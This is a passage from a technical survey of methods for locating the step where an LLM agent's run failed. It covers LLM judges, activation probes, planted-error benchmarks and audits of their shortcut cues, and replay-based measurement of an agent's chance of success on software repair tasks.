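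How a model is asked to find the step can matter as much as which model is used. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older GPT-5 identified the labelled step in 18.5% of the short runs when it read the whole run at once, and in 41.8% with binary search. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on all 184 runs, using the Chinese model GLM-5.2 as the judge for each. The last two rows show more elaborate methods, explained below.

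| Method | Exact step | Within one step | Within three steps | Right agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 17.9% | 46.7% | 68.5% | 62.5% |
| Step by step | 27.2% | 41.3% | 60.9% | 46.7% |
| Binary search | 31.5% | 44.6% | 60.9% | 54.9% |
| AgentRx (checks rules) | 38.6% | 51.6% | 67.9% | 59.8% |
| Deng and colleagues (follow dependencies) | 52.7% | 57.1% | 71.7% | 72.3% |

The all-at-once judge is the least accurate at naming the exact step, but it does nearly as well as the best method when answers within three steps count as correct. It often found the right part of the log but named a neighbouring step, perhaps because it miscounted. That may be good enough for an engineer who only wants to know where to start reading. However, the looser measure is easy to meet on short runs, since three steps either way can cover most of a ten-step run.

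### Following an error through the run

One mistake can make many later steps look wrong. To separate the source from its consequences, Deng and colleagues have the judge record which steps used the results of which earlier ones. In one run, a team of agents had to count the films that two top-ten lists had in common:

- At step 12, a browsing agent retrieved a table that ranked *Demon Slayer* tenth in the domestic list and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it.
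- At step 16, a second agent compared the lists. It put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the domestic top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*.
- At step 19, the team gave the answer as five. The correct answer was six.

A judge that looks for the visibly wrong step might choose step 19. If it also has the links from step 12 to 16 and from 16 to 19, it can trace the wrong number in step 19 back to the comparison in step 16, then check that comparison against the table in step 12. The table was correct, so the error began at step 16, which matches the human label.

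The full method collects suspicious steps, traces where each got its information and how later steps used it, and then has the judge choose one. The labelled step was among the final candidates in 83% of runs, but the judge chose it in only 53%, so picking the right candidate is harder than finding it. Keeping the candidates but removing the links between them lowered accuracy from 52.7% to 40.2%. The links are harder to recover in longer runs. In runs of 33 to 130 steps, the method identified the labelled step only 17% of the time.

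*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a type to each link. A later step may continue an earlier one, repeat it, correct it, ignore it or introduce a new error, and some steps lead nowhere. In the film example, step 19 continues step 16, so the blame passes back to step 16. It stops there because step 16 introduces a new error into correct information from step 12. Before examining individual steps, the judge writes down how the task should be solved, because an agent that starts from a wrong assumption can still produce a consistent record. With its best judges, the method reached 46.0% on the short runs and 29.1% on the long ones.

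Both methods end with the judge deciding whether correcting a given step would have made the run succeed, the same question annotators ask themselves. The judge decides from the log, and nobody reruns the agent to check.

### Rules that a correct run should satisfy

AgentRx gives the judge a list of the constraints that a run violated. In the membership-file example, one constraint could be that conversion must not reduce the number of dates, which the agent broke at step 6 when it overwrote the file. Another could be that the script must read dates in the order stated in the notes, which the agent broke at step 4. Neither violation is at step 2, where the misreading happened, so the judge would still have to work backwards from the violations to find the labelled step.

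In the tests by Deng and colleagues, AgentRx identified the exact step in 36% to 40% of the Who&When runs, depending on the judge. It did better than all three basic methods with every judge, though with DeepSeek V4 Pro it was only about one percentage point ahead of binary search.

### Learning from successes and from unlabelled failures

Successful runs are easy to collect, and nobody has to label their steps. Yeh and colleagues trained a small network on about 100 of them. A language model reads each run, and its internal activations, the numbers it computes along the way, give every step a position in an abstract space. The small network learns the paths that successful runs take through this space. For a failed run, the suspicion score of step t is

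e(t) = ‖h(t) − ĥ(t)‖²

where h(t) is the actual position of the step and ĥ(t) is where the network would place it in a successful run. On tool-use tasks like those in its training data, the method flagged faulty steps with an F1 score of 0.42, compared with 0.18 for GPT-5. But two standard anomaly detectors that ignore the order of the steps scored 0.41, so most of the gain came from learning what normal steps look like rather than from modelling the path.

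An unusual step isn't necessarily a mistake, and the method does badly when it has to name one step. In tests by Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues and in *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), it found the labelled step in 10% to 20% of the short Who&When runs, compared with 12% to 16% for random guesses.

Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues learn from failed runs instead, again without step labels. Even in a failed run most steps are ordinary, so the main patterns in the activations reflect ordinary behaviour, and a step that fits them poorly gets a high score. These scores tend to peak too late, because the failed retries after a mistake look stranger than the mistake. The method therefore passes part of each score back to the earlier steps that the later one drew on, which it estimates from the model's attention:

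new score of step i = S(i) + γ × B(i)

S(i) is the step's own score, B(i) is the weighted average score of the later steps that depend on it, and γ sets how much of that average to add. Suppose a wrong command at step 4 scores 2 and a failed retry at step 8 scores 3. If only step 8 depends on step 4 and γ = 0.6, step 4's score rises to 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8, above step 8's, which stays at 3 because it is the last step.

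The correction raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small open model, from 39.2% to 47.6% on the short runs and by about one percentage point, to 34.5%, on the long ones. The researchers used labels from a fifth of the runs to choose the settings, so the method still needs some labelled data.

### Reading a score from the trained model

Many models go through a last phase of training by trial and error, which makes actions that lead to success more likely. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, compare the finished model with an earlier version of itself and call the difference progress advantage:

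A(s, a) = β × log(π(a|s) / π₀(a|s))

Here s is all the text so far and a is the next piece of text. The finished model gives a the probability π, the earlier version gives it π₀, and β is a constant from training. With β = 1, a piece of text scores log 4, or 1.39, if training raised its probability from 10% to 40%, and −1.39 if training lowered it from 40% to 10%. The method combines these scores for each step and picks the step with the lowest result.

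In theory, this score measures how much better or worse an action is than the model's average prospects from the same state. It is similar to the value drop in chess, but can be calculated without playing anything out. However, the proof assumes that training reached its optimum, and the correct earlier version of the model is often not public. In an experiment on a puzzle game, the researchers used the score to pick one of 128 attempts at each puzzle. With the correct earlier version, they picked a successful attempt every time, but with a more distant one, they did only 4.1 points better than a random choice.

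On the long Who&When runs, the method was about as accurate as AgenTracer, a model trained specifically for failure attribution. Jin and colleagues report that AgenTracer's accuracy on those runs was 20.7%. A different model from the one doing the scoring produced the runs, so the scores reflect what the scoring model learned in training rather than the failed agent's chances of success.

### Do models know more than they answer?

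Zheng and colleagues suspected that judges do badly because their answers leave out information that the models hold internally. They tested this with linear probes, which are classifiers that compute a weighted sum of a model's activations. They fed the Who&When runs to seven small open models and recorded the activations at the end of every step. They then trained the probes on labelled runs to separate the labelled steps from the rest. On a new run, the predicted step is the one with the highest probe score.

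The table compares the probes with each model's best result from three kinds of prompt. The "graft" columns are for an intervention described below.

| Model | Prompt, short | Probe, short | Graft, short | Prompt, long | Probe, long | Graft, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 23.8% | 36.5% | 38.1% | 10.7% | 25.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 20.6% | 44.4% | 33.3% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 25.0% |
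| Qwen 7B | 14.3% | 47.6% | 30.2% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama 1B | 20.6% | 36.5% | 34.9% | 3.6% | 21.4% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3B | 22.2% | 46.0% | 34.9% | 7.1% | 28.6% | 25.0% |
| Gemma 1B | 14.3% | 42.9% | 23.8% | 3.6% | 17.9% | 21.4% |
| Gemma 4B | 11.1% | 44.4% | 22.2% | 7.1% | 21.4% | 17.9% |

Qwen 7B's step-by-step answers were right in 12.7% of the short runs, and its best prompt reached 14.3%. The probe found the labelled step in 47.6%, about as often as GPT-5.6 or Opus 5 did in their answers. Zheng and colleagues call the difference between the probe's accuracy and that of Qwen's answers a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

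The researchers' intervention, which they call grafting, is meant to close the gap between the model's answers and the probe's. It works on attention heads, the parts of a model that determine which earlier text it draws on. Using the labelled runs, the researchers found up to five heads that tended to focus on the labelled step, and up to five others that contributed most to the step number the model gave as its answer. On a new run, they use the first group to choose a step, then push the second group's output towards that step's number. For Qwen 7B on the short runs, this raised the number of correct answers from 9 to 19 out of 63. The probe got 30, so grafting closed about half of the gap. On the long runs, it gained only one correct answer.

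The probe scores may be somewhat too high. The researchers tried a probe at two places in every layer, 56 in total for Qwen 7B, and do not explain how they chose which one to report. If they picked the place that did best on the test runs, some of the probe's lead is luck.

### The error or the annotators' habits?

A probe learns whatever predicts the labels, which may include annotators' habits that have little to do with the error, such as a tendency to label early steps or to blame certain kinds of agent. A judge that only gets a prompt has seen no labels, so it cannot have learned these habits. Some of the gap between the probe and the judge may therefore come from what the probe learned from the labels, rather than from knowledge that the model had but left out of its answer.

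Some results suggest that a method can find the labelled step without understanding the run. Jin and colleagues found that always naming the first step is right in 16% of the short runs, so position alone carries information. The probe on Qwen 0.5B reached 36.5%, although a model that small can hardly follow a web search well enough to judge it. When Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues replaced the patterns they had learned from failed runs with random directions, their method still found 33.3% of the labelled steps in the short runs.

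Other results suggest that the activations reflect the errors themselves. Jin and colleagues trained a scorer on their own collection of runs and tested it on Who&When, where it found 45.4% of the labelled steps in the short runs and 33.3% in the long ones. The scorer wasn't trained on the Who&When labels, so it can't have learned the experts' habits from them. But both datasets define the decisive step in the same way, so their annotators may share some habits.

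A better test would be to train a probe on labels made under one rule and try it on labels made under another. For example, TraceElephant labels the step where a checker lets an error through, while LongRCA Bench labels the step that introduced the error. A probe that recognises errors should give both steps high scores, whichever rule it was trained on. Zheng and colleagues used only Who&When, so their results can't show whether a probe recognises errors.

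### When the errors are planted

Because human labels are slow to make and sometimes doubtful, some researchers plant errors themselves, so they know where each one is. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, added an instruction to the prompt at one step to make the agent go wrong there, then let the run continue.

Judges do much better on planted errors. With the basic methods, the judges that Deng and colleagues tested found 64% to 72% of the planted errors in Who&When Pro, compared with 15% to 38% of the labelled steps in Who&When. The scorer by Jin and colleagues found 91.4% of the planted errors after training on part of Who&When Pro. These higher scores are partly due to easier runs, since a random guess is right 26% of the time on this benchmark.

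A planted error may also stand out for reasons unrelated to its effect. If someone replaced one move in a grandmaster game with a beginner's move, a reader could probably spot it by its style without working out what it lost. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, propose four tests for whether a judge has checked a step against the rest of the run or has merely relied on such cues:

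- Input restriction: can a simple program find the labelled step from part of the run, such as a single step or its position?
- Cue following: if the researchers move the cue and leave the error where it is, does the judge's answer change?
- Residual accuracy: how often is the judge right on the runs that the simple program gets wrong?
- Aggregation: does the ranking of two methods survive a different mix of failures or a different way of scoring?

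### One step is enough to find a planted error

For the first test, Xu and Gao trained a classifier that counts words and scores each step separately, so it cannot detect a contradiction between two steps. They tried it on the two systems in Who&When Pro that record the agent's reasoning. It found the planted error in all 311 runs from ALFAgent, which plays a text game about household tasks. In the much larger set from smolagents, it found 95.2% of the errors from the reasoning alone.

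In one ALFAgent run, the agent was looking for a book and noted at step 7 that a drawer was empty. At step 8, where the error was planted, it said the book "has been accounted for" and went to put it on the sofa. A reader needs the earlier steps to know that this is false. The classifier had only learned which words are common in planted errors, and gave high weights to "already", "so" and "now".

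ALFAgent runs have a second cue, which is that no reasoning is recorded after the planted step. A rule that picks the last step with recorded reasoning is right in 310 of the 311 runs, without using the text of any step. In the other systems, a rule that always picks one of the last two steps finds many of the errors.

### What happens when the cue moves

Xu and Gao tested whether judges rely on where the reasoning stops. They filled in the missing reasoning after the error with plausible sentences about the task. The error stayed at the same step, but the last step with reasoning was now step 30 in every run.

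GPT-4.1's share of errors found fell by 4.2 points from 58.8%, and Claude Sonnet 5's fell by 9.0 points from 57.2%. None of their 361 correct answers moved to step 30. Rewording the planted step made almost no difference to either judge's results. Removing all the reasoning lowered their scores by more than 40 points, so both judges depend on it, but they weren't simply picking the step where it stopped.

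The researchers used the benchmark's labels to train two small Qwen models as judges. They trained each model twice, and all four versions found 99.7% to 100% of the errors in the original runs.

| Judge | Original runs | Points lost when the cue moved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 58.8% | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% | 9.0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, trained on the labels | 99.7% to 100% | 97.7 and 99.0 |
| Qwen 8B, trained on the labels | 99.7% to 100% | 30.9 and 35.7 |

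The added sentences themselves can explain only a small part of these losses. They lowered the 8B model's score by 4.5 points before it was trained on the labels, and lowered the score of the word-counting classifier, which cannot detect where the reasoning stops, by 9 points. The trained judges' answers seldom moved to step 30 either. Most of their new wrong answers fell between the error and the end of the run. So the judges depended on the cue without following it exactly, and checking only whether their answers moved to step 30 would have missed this dependence.

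Residual accuracy cannot be measured on ALFAgent, because the classifier makes no mistakes there, which leaves no runs on which to test the judges. Xu and Gao also acknowledge that some planted steps may state the mistake so plainly that a careful reader could recognize it from the step alone. Their tests cannot distinguish such cases from those where the planting left traces.

### Planted and natural failures reverse the ranking

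AFTraj, another benchmark, mixes 108 planted errors with 55 natural failures, in which agents went wrong by themselves. The word-counting classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of the 163 errors, but they had only 36 in common. GPT-4.1 was right on 46 of the 81 runs that the classifier got wrong, a residual accuracy of 57%.

| Failures | Word-counting classifier | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 108 planted | 65.7% | 48.1% |
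| 55 natural | 20.0% | 54.5% |
| All 163 | 50.3% | 50.3% |

The classifier leads GPT-4.1 by 17.6 points on planted errors and trails it by 34.5 on natural ones. The two methods tie when the share of planted errors, p, satisfies 17.6 × p = 34.5 × (1 − p), which gives p = 66%. The benchmark's share is 66.3%, so they score almost the same overall. With an even mix, GPT-4.1 would score 51% and the classifier 43%. Natural errors matter most to a team diagnosing real failures, and the classifier is nearly useless on them.

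All the coding failures in AFTraj are planted, while most of the natural failures come from other agent tasks, so the kind of task may explain part of the reversal. Xu and Gao therefore looked at 468 failures from agent tasks alone. A classifier that read the words of each step found 64% of the planted errors and 58% of the natural ones. A classifier that saw only features such as the step's position and length found 45% of the planted errors and 63% of the natural ones. Reading the words gave better results only for planted errors, but natural failures also have cues that a classifier can use without reading what the agent wrote.

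The scoring method can also hide differences. Aegis, a third benchmark, tests whether a model can identify which agents in a team were at fault. Its main score gives partial credit, and by that measure GPT-4.1 (50.0%) barely beats a program that blames every agent (49.2%). If only the exact set of agents at fault counts, GPT-4.1 scores 20.7% and the program 1.5%.

### What a high score can prove

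A high score shows that a judge can reproduce a benchmark's labels on runs like those in the benchmark. It is evidence that the judge has followed the run only if simple rules fail on the same runs and the judge's answers stay the same when irrelevant features change. The Qwen models with nearly perfect scores on ALFAgent do not meet the second condition. No score shows that correcting the named step would have saved the run, because the judge's answer is compared with a label and not with the result of a second attempt with that step corrected.

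A low score is also ambiguous, because a judge that names a different but equally defensible step is marked wrong. On LongRCA Bench, two people who read the same long run chose the same step only 40% of the time. Recent models' scores of 25% to 39% on the long Who&When runs may therefore be closer to human performance than they look, although the datasets differ and the Who&When experts discussed their doubtful cases.

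Another way to evaluate a diagnosis is to test whether it helps an agent improve. Deng and colleagues gave their method's diagnoses to a system that rewrites an agent's instructions after failures. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, the agents then scored 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's own failure analysis, with accuracy rising from 63% to 78% in the best case. The system received a full explanation of each failure along with the step, so the explanation may have contributed more to the improvement than the step's location did.

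## Measuring the agent's own chance of success from each step

For many software tasks, researchers can test what would have happened if a run had gone differently, which annotators and judges have to guess. They rebuild the state after a given step, let the same agent continue from there many times, and count how often it succeeds. Repeating this along the run produces a graph much like the one a chess website draws under a game. The agent's usual mistakes after each step lower its success rate on this graph, whereas a chess engine's score is based on strong play from that point on.

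### Dividing a failure among the steps

The history hₜ contains the task and everything the agent did and saw in its first t steps. Shen and colleagues write the prefix value at that point as V(hₜ), the agent's chance of success with the remaining B − t steps, where B is the number of steps allowed for the whole task. V(h₀) is therefore the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, and V is 0 at the end of a failed run. The value drop at step t and that step's share of the responsibility are

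Δₜ = V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ)

share of step t = Δₜ / V(h₀)

In a run of three steps, the drops add up to

[V(h₀) − V(h₁)] + [V(h₁) − V(h₂)] + [V(h₂) − V(h₃)] = V(h₀) − V(h₃)

The values in the middle cancel, as they would for any number of steps. If the run failed, V(h₃) is 0, so the drops add up to the starting success rate and the shares to 100%. In this invented run, an agent tries to fix a bug:

| Step | What the agent does | V before | V after | Drop | Share |
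|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads a long file that has little to do with the bug | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 8% |
| 2 | Decides that the bug is in class A, when it is in class B | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 75% |
| 3 | Hands in a change to class A | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 17% |

The best-play value stays the same through the first two steps, because a perfect player could still turn to class B and fix the bug. It falls only at step 3, when handing in the change ends the run. By prefix value, however, step 2 is responsible for three quarters of the failure.

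V can also rise, which a best-play value cannot do when an agent works alone. The value before a step is an average over everything the agent might do next. Suppose that at step 2 the agent picks class B half the time and class A the other half, and that it always succeeds after B but only 10% of the time after A. The value before the choice is 0.5 × 1.00 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55, so picking class B would have raised it by 0.45 and given that step a negative share. A drop therefore means that the agent did worse than it does on average from the same position.

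Bad luck with a tool can lower the value too. In *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, He, Shi and colleagues (2026) use the same additive scheme and split each change in value into the effect of the action and the effect of the result it returned. If a sensible search returns misleading results, the loss is counted under the result, and the remedy is a better search tool rather than better planning.

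### From maths solutions to agents

Researchers first scored steps in this way on written solutions to maths problems. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) took the idea from Monte Carlo tree search, in which game-playing programs evaluate a position by trying out continuations. They defined a step's quality as its potential to lead to the right answer, and had a language model complete the solution eight times from each step. Their "soft" score is the fraction of completions that are correct. Their "hard" score counts a step as good if at least one completion is correct. This is lenient, because a step with a 10% chance of success passes 57% of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). Even so, training on such scores raised one small model's accuracy on school maths problems from 77.9% to 84.1% without human labels.

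The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a small Microsoft model, applies the idea to single tokens, which are words or parts of words. In its main example, GPT-4o starts a problem with a 31% chance of success. Sampling the word "negative" makes success likely, and a token soon afterwards puts it at risk again. The researchers estimated these chances by running 529 completions after every token. For routine use, they split a solution into segments and keep dividing only those where the chance changes sharply. They search only questions that the model answers correctly 20% to 80% of the time, because sharp changes are rare in very easy or very hard ones.

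According to the report, these pivotal tokens "often are not actual mistakes". In one solution, the model started to multiply both sides of an equation by each denominator separately. That is as valid as cross-multiplying, but this model was less likely to reach the right answer that way.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that this difference between a correct step and a promising one causes trouble in practice. A model may recover from a wrong step or spoil a correct one, so its completions do not show whether the step itself was right. They trained models to find the first error in a solution, using labels from three sources:

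| Source of the labels | Training examples | Average F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Completions from each step | 860,000 | 40.1 |
| A language model as judge | 860,000 | 46.5 |
| Human annotators | 264,000 | 56.5 |

The human labels worked best, although there were far fewer of them. When the researchers kept only the solutions for which the completions and the judge gave the same location for the error, about 40% of the data remained.

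*SCAN* (2025) explains that scores of this kind measure the potential of whichever model completes the solution, which can be different from the model that wrote it. According to *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026), Setlur and colleagues (2024) deliberately reward steps that improve a second model's chances. This dependence on the completing model is a defect when judging whether a step is correct, but we want it when locating where a particular agent lost a task, provided that the same agent does the continuing.

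Small samples make the estimate unreliable for either purpose. If the true chance is 50%, an estimate from eight continuations is typically off by about 18 percentage points, so two neighbouring steps can easily seem to have different chances of success when they don't. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) therefore counts a drop only if it is statistically significant. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) trains its scorer on the number of successes out of the number of tries, instead of treating the fraction as the true chance.

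### How Shen and colleagues drew the curves

The main study of agents gave Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight Chinese model, 150 software repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug reports with tests that decide whether a fix works. The agent could take up to 100 steps and attempted each task eight times. It succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. Shen and colleagues took failed runs only from the 21 tasks with two to six successes, because those are the tasks on which the agent had a real chance to lose. They measured 47 failed runs as follows:

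1. They restarted the software environment and repeated the recorded commands in order. After each one, they compared the output and the changed files with the original record, and they dropped the run if anything differed.
2. At every fifth step up to step 50, and every tenth after that, they let the agent continue eight times. It received its original messages and nothing else, and had only the remaining steps of its budget.
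3. Where two neighbouring points differed by at least 25 percentage points, they measured the point halfway between them and kept halving the gap to narrow down the drop.
4. They raised the sample to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop.
5. They looked for the point of no return by raising the sample to 24 at points where no continuation had succeeded.
6. They ran at least 16 continuations just before and just after each step that a judge had labelled.

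This took an average of 331 continuations per run, 55 of which were used only to test the labels. The researchers repeated the study with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B, and measured 60 of its failed runs.

Here, "no return" means that the agent's chance of success is below the study's limit of 15% with 95% confidence, so success may still be possible. If all 24 continuations from a point fail, the chance is below about 10% at that confidence, and the point qualifies. If even one succeeds, it doesn't. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) uses a similar definition for a robot-control model in a simulator, but with only four continuations per point. A robot with a 30% chance of success would fail all four about a quarter of the time, although that paper reduces the risk of mislabelling such a point by requiring the chance to be low at every later point it measured as well.

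### The labels against the curves

Four OpenAI models judged the 47 failed runs, mixed with ten successful ones. Each model had to identify the earliest step that was wrong given the evidence available at the time and that contributed to the failure, or answer that there was no mistake. Claude Opus 5.5 and a human with a software background each labelled 30 of the failed runs and all ten successful ones.

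| Source | Before the largest drop | At it | After it | After the point of no return | "No mistake" | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 23 | 3 | 12 | 8 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 24 | 3 | 12 | 7 | 1 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 11 | 4 of 10 |
| OpenAI o3 | 9 | 0 | 8 | 17 | 13 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (30 runs) | 3 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 11 | 0 of 10 |
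| Human (30 runs) | 3 | 2 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 1 of 10 |

Only 7 of the four judges' 162 labels were at the largest drop in the agent's chance of success, and those 7 came from three runs. The human did slightly better, with 2 of 23. Results were similar for the smaller agent's runs, where 14 of 217 labels were at the largest drop. The two GPT-6 judges also flagged all ten of that agent's successful runs.

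The measurements at the labelled steps are stronger evidence because they do not depend on which drop was the largest. The four judges labelled 95 different steps. The agent's measured chance of success did not fall at 64 of them, fell by less than 20 percentage points at 27, and fell by more at only 4. It also did not fall at 5 of the 10 human-labelled steps that the researchers measured.

With 16 continuations on each side, these measurements can miss small drops. If a step lowered the true chance of success from 35% to 25%, about a third of such measurements would show no drop. They would miss a fall from 50% to 20% only about 5% of the time. So some of the 64 steps probably did a little harm, but few can have removed most of the agent's chance.

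In one run on the plotting library Matplotlib, the agent had correctly reproduced a spacing bug and was reading the right class at step 5. From there, 9 of 32 continuations succeeded. At step 6 it searched for a different class because it had decided that class handled the spacing, and none of the 32 continuations from that step succeeded. The search command itself did no damage. Three judges chose step 17 as the decisive mistake, where the agent first stated its wrong diagnosis in full, and o3 chose step 49, a test run that passed.

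The curves can also reveal a loss that no judge noticed. In a run on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, all four judges found no mistake, but the agent's estimated chance of success fell by about 65 percentage points at step 19, and none of its continuations from there succeeded. When the researchers restarted the task from the beginning and allowed the agent only the 81 steps it had left, it solved the task in seven of eight attempts.

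Late labels may partly reflect hindsight. In a study by He and colleagues, GPT-5.5 assessed 70 runs of an agent that searches for the files relevant to a bug, once with the later steps hidden and once with the full record. With the full record, the step it blamed moved later in 59 of the runs, and by more than half the length of the run on average. GPT-5.5 also tended to label late in the study by Shen and colleagues, but the newer GPT-6 judges, which also saw the full record, more often labelled too early.

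The labels still contain some information. Steps within one step of a GPT-6 judge's label account for an average of 16% of the run's total loss, compared with 14% for the human's labels and 4% for a random step. A small model, GPT-6 Luna, agreed best with the other judges, but the steps around its labels accounted for only 7% of the loss. A benchmark that scores judges by their agreement with labels could therefore rank a model higher even if it is worse at finding where the agent lost its chance of success.

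### Sudden and gradual losses

Shen and colleagues call a failure a cliff if its largest drop makes up at least half of all the drops in the run combined, and erosion otherwise. The invented run at the start of this section is a cliff, since one step accounts for 75% of the loss. Of the 47 real failures, 17 were cliffs and 30 were erosion. The smaller agent had 20 cliffs and 40 cases of erosion. The method correctly classified 92% of 2,000 artificial curves whose true shape was known, so noise alone is unlikely to explain why most failures were gradual.

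In a run on the algebra library SymPy, the agent's chance of success was about 75% at step 5 and fell gradually over the next twenty steps, while the agent pursued a wrong idea about where an error value came from. Two judges labelled step 7, where the idea first appeared. The other two labelled step 34, where the agent applied its fix, six steps after the point of no return. Instructing judges to name one step works poorly for a run like this.

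The largest drop tended to come early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. Most of these steps looked unremarkable, and 81% only read something, compared with 75% of all steps. Edits made up 6% of the steps with the largest drop but 31% of the steps that judges labelled. The judges more often picked the step where the agent wrote its wrong idea into the code, though it had often been working from that idea for a while.

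### Does restarting at the measured point help?

If the curves show where the agent lost its chance of success, they should also show when to give up and start again. A restart after step t leaves 100 − t steps for the new attempt. The researchers estimated a restart's chance of success from how often the agent's original eight runs had succeeded within that many steps. They defined the restart point as the first step at which this chance was at least 10 percentage points higher than the chance of success from continuing. Of the 47 runs, 30 had a restart point.

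| Where the agent restarts | Failed runs restarted | Expected success on the failed runs | Expected success on all runs of these tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0% | 44% |
| Measured restart point | 30 | 29% | 57% |
| Largest drop | 47 | 26% | 56% |
| Point of no return | 47 | 20% | 53% |
| Label of GPT-6.1 Sol | 46 | 32% | 40% |
| Label of GPT-6 Astra | 46 | 32% | 37% |
| Label of GPT-5.5 | 36 | 16% | 36% |
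| Label of OpenAI o3 | 34 | 12% | 41% |
| Always after step 10 | 47 | 37% | 37% |

Restarting at the measured point raises expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the step any judge labels lowers it. o3's labels lower it mainly because they come after 44 steps on average, which often leaves too few steps for a new attempt.

The GPT-6 judges do worse overall for a different reason. They also flag most successful runs, and restarting one of those may throw away a success. On the failed runs alone, restarting at their labels works slightly better than restarting at the measured point. The rules based on the curves avoid this problem because the researchers had curves only for failed runs and assumed that those rules would never interrupt a run that was going to succeed. Under the same assumption, the GPT-6 judges would do about as well as the measured restart point. The comparison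 therefore shows that these judges cannot tell failing runs from successful ones, but not that their labels are bad places to restart a run already known to be failing.

The researchers also carried out real restarts, eight for each of the 30 runs that had a restart point. The agent succeeded in 39% of them, compared with a prediction of 45% and an estimated 26% if it had continued. But 13 of the 30 restart points were at step 0, before the agent had done anything, where restarting and continuing are the same thing. Separating the published results for the two groups gives a clearer picture:

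| Restart point | Runs | Estimated success if it continues | Predicted success after a restart | Observed success after a restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 13 | 27% | 45% | 26% |
| A later step | 17 | 25% | 45% | 49% |

The apparent advantage at step 0 was due to chance. These tasks qualified because the agent had been lucky in its original eight runs, and it succeeded less often when run again. At the later points, restarting roughly doubled the agent's chance of success. That gain may be somewhat overestimated, because the researchers chose points where the estimated chance of success from continuing was low and did not measure it again afterwards.

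### How reliable are the curves?

To test how well the method finds the largest drop, Shen and colleagues treated their measured curves as the truth and simulated the whole procedure twenty times on each. It found the exact step in 28% of the repeats and came within three steps in 47%. It did better on cliffs (39% exact) than on erosion (22%), where several small drops could be mistaken for the largest. Even a perfect judge would therefore match the measured step only about a quarter of the time. The four judges' rate of 4% is still low compared with that, but there is little reason to score anyone by whether they name the exact step.

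The researchers consider the point of no return more robust because it has to pass a statistical test. The definition also requires the agent's chance of success to stay low at every later step, but their search does not check this. In four of the 47 runs, the largest drop came after the supposed point of no return. In one of them, on the documentation tool Sphinx, the point of no return was step 76, yet four of eight continuations succeeded from step 94 and all eight from step 96. The original run reached its limit of 100 steps, so the agent may have had a working fix by then but not submitted it.

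The shrinking budget affects other results too. An agent resumed at step 80 has only 20 steps left, so its chance of success may fall because few steps remain, not because it made an error. Of the main agent's continuations, 31% failed by running out of steps. For ten runs, the researchers repeated the first round of measurements with a fresh budget of 100 steps at every point, and the largest drop moved later in four of them. For the smaller agent, it moved later in all ten. Measuring with the remaining budget is right for deciding whether to restart, but a drop measured this way late in a long run is weak evidence of a mistake.

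Replay worked for 70 of the 94 runs the researchers tried. The others usually failed because a command printed something that changes each time, such as a random code or a list in arbitrary order. Rebuilding the exact state would be harder for tasks that involve live websites or other people.

The choice of tasks matters more. The agent failed 380 of its original 1,200 attempts, and 280 of those failures were on tasks that it solved once or never. On such tasks, the chance of success is close to zero from the start, so a mistake can barely lower it and the curve stays flat. The method therefore reveals little about nearly three quarters of this agent's failures, including those that show what it cannot do at all. An annotator can still find the error by reading the run.

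Both agents come from one model family and worked on one set of tasks, all four main judges come from one company, and only one human judged the runs. That human agreed with Claude Opus 5.5 on 15 of the 30 failed runs, more than with any of the OpenAI judges, but these results don't show how often two humans would have agreed.

An independent attempt by He and colleagues to measure the effects of single steps found no clear ones. They ran 1,901 continuations from 190 points in 38 file-search tasks, eight from each point. About 5% of the steps seemed to have an effect, which is what chance alone would produce, and none remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing so many. The task explained much more of the variation in results than the position of the step did. These results suggest that eight continuations per point, on tasks chosen without regard to difficulty, are too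 few to locate a decisive step. They are consistent with the large drops in the repair tasks, because Shen and colleagues selected tasks with middling success rates and used up to 32 continuations where a drop looked likely.

### Errors that cost the agent nothing

If an annotator labels a step where V does not change, that step may still be an error. The invented cases below show how this can happen. The last column gives the agent's chance of success if someone replaced the wrong step with a correct one.

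| Case | V before the error | V after the error | V after a corrected step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent makes this error half the time | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| The agent always makes this error | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| The agent makes the error but reliably repairs it | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| The agent had already lost the task | 0 | 0 | 0 |

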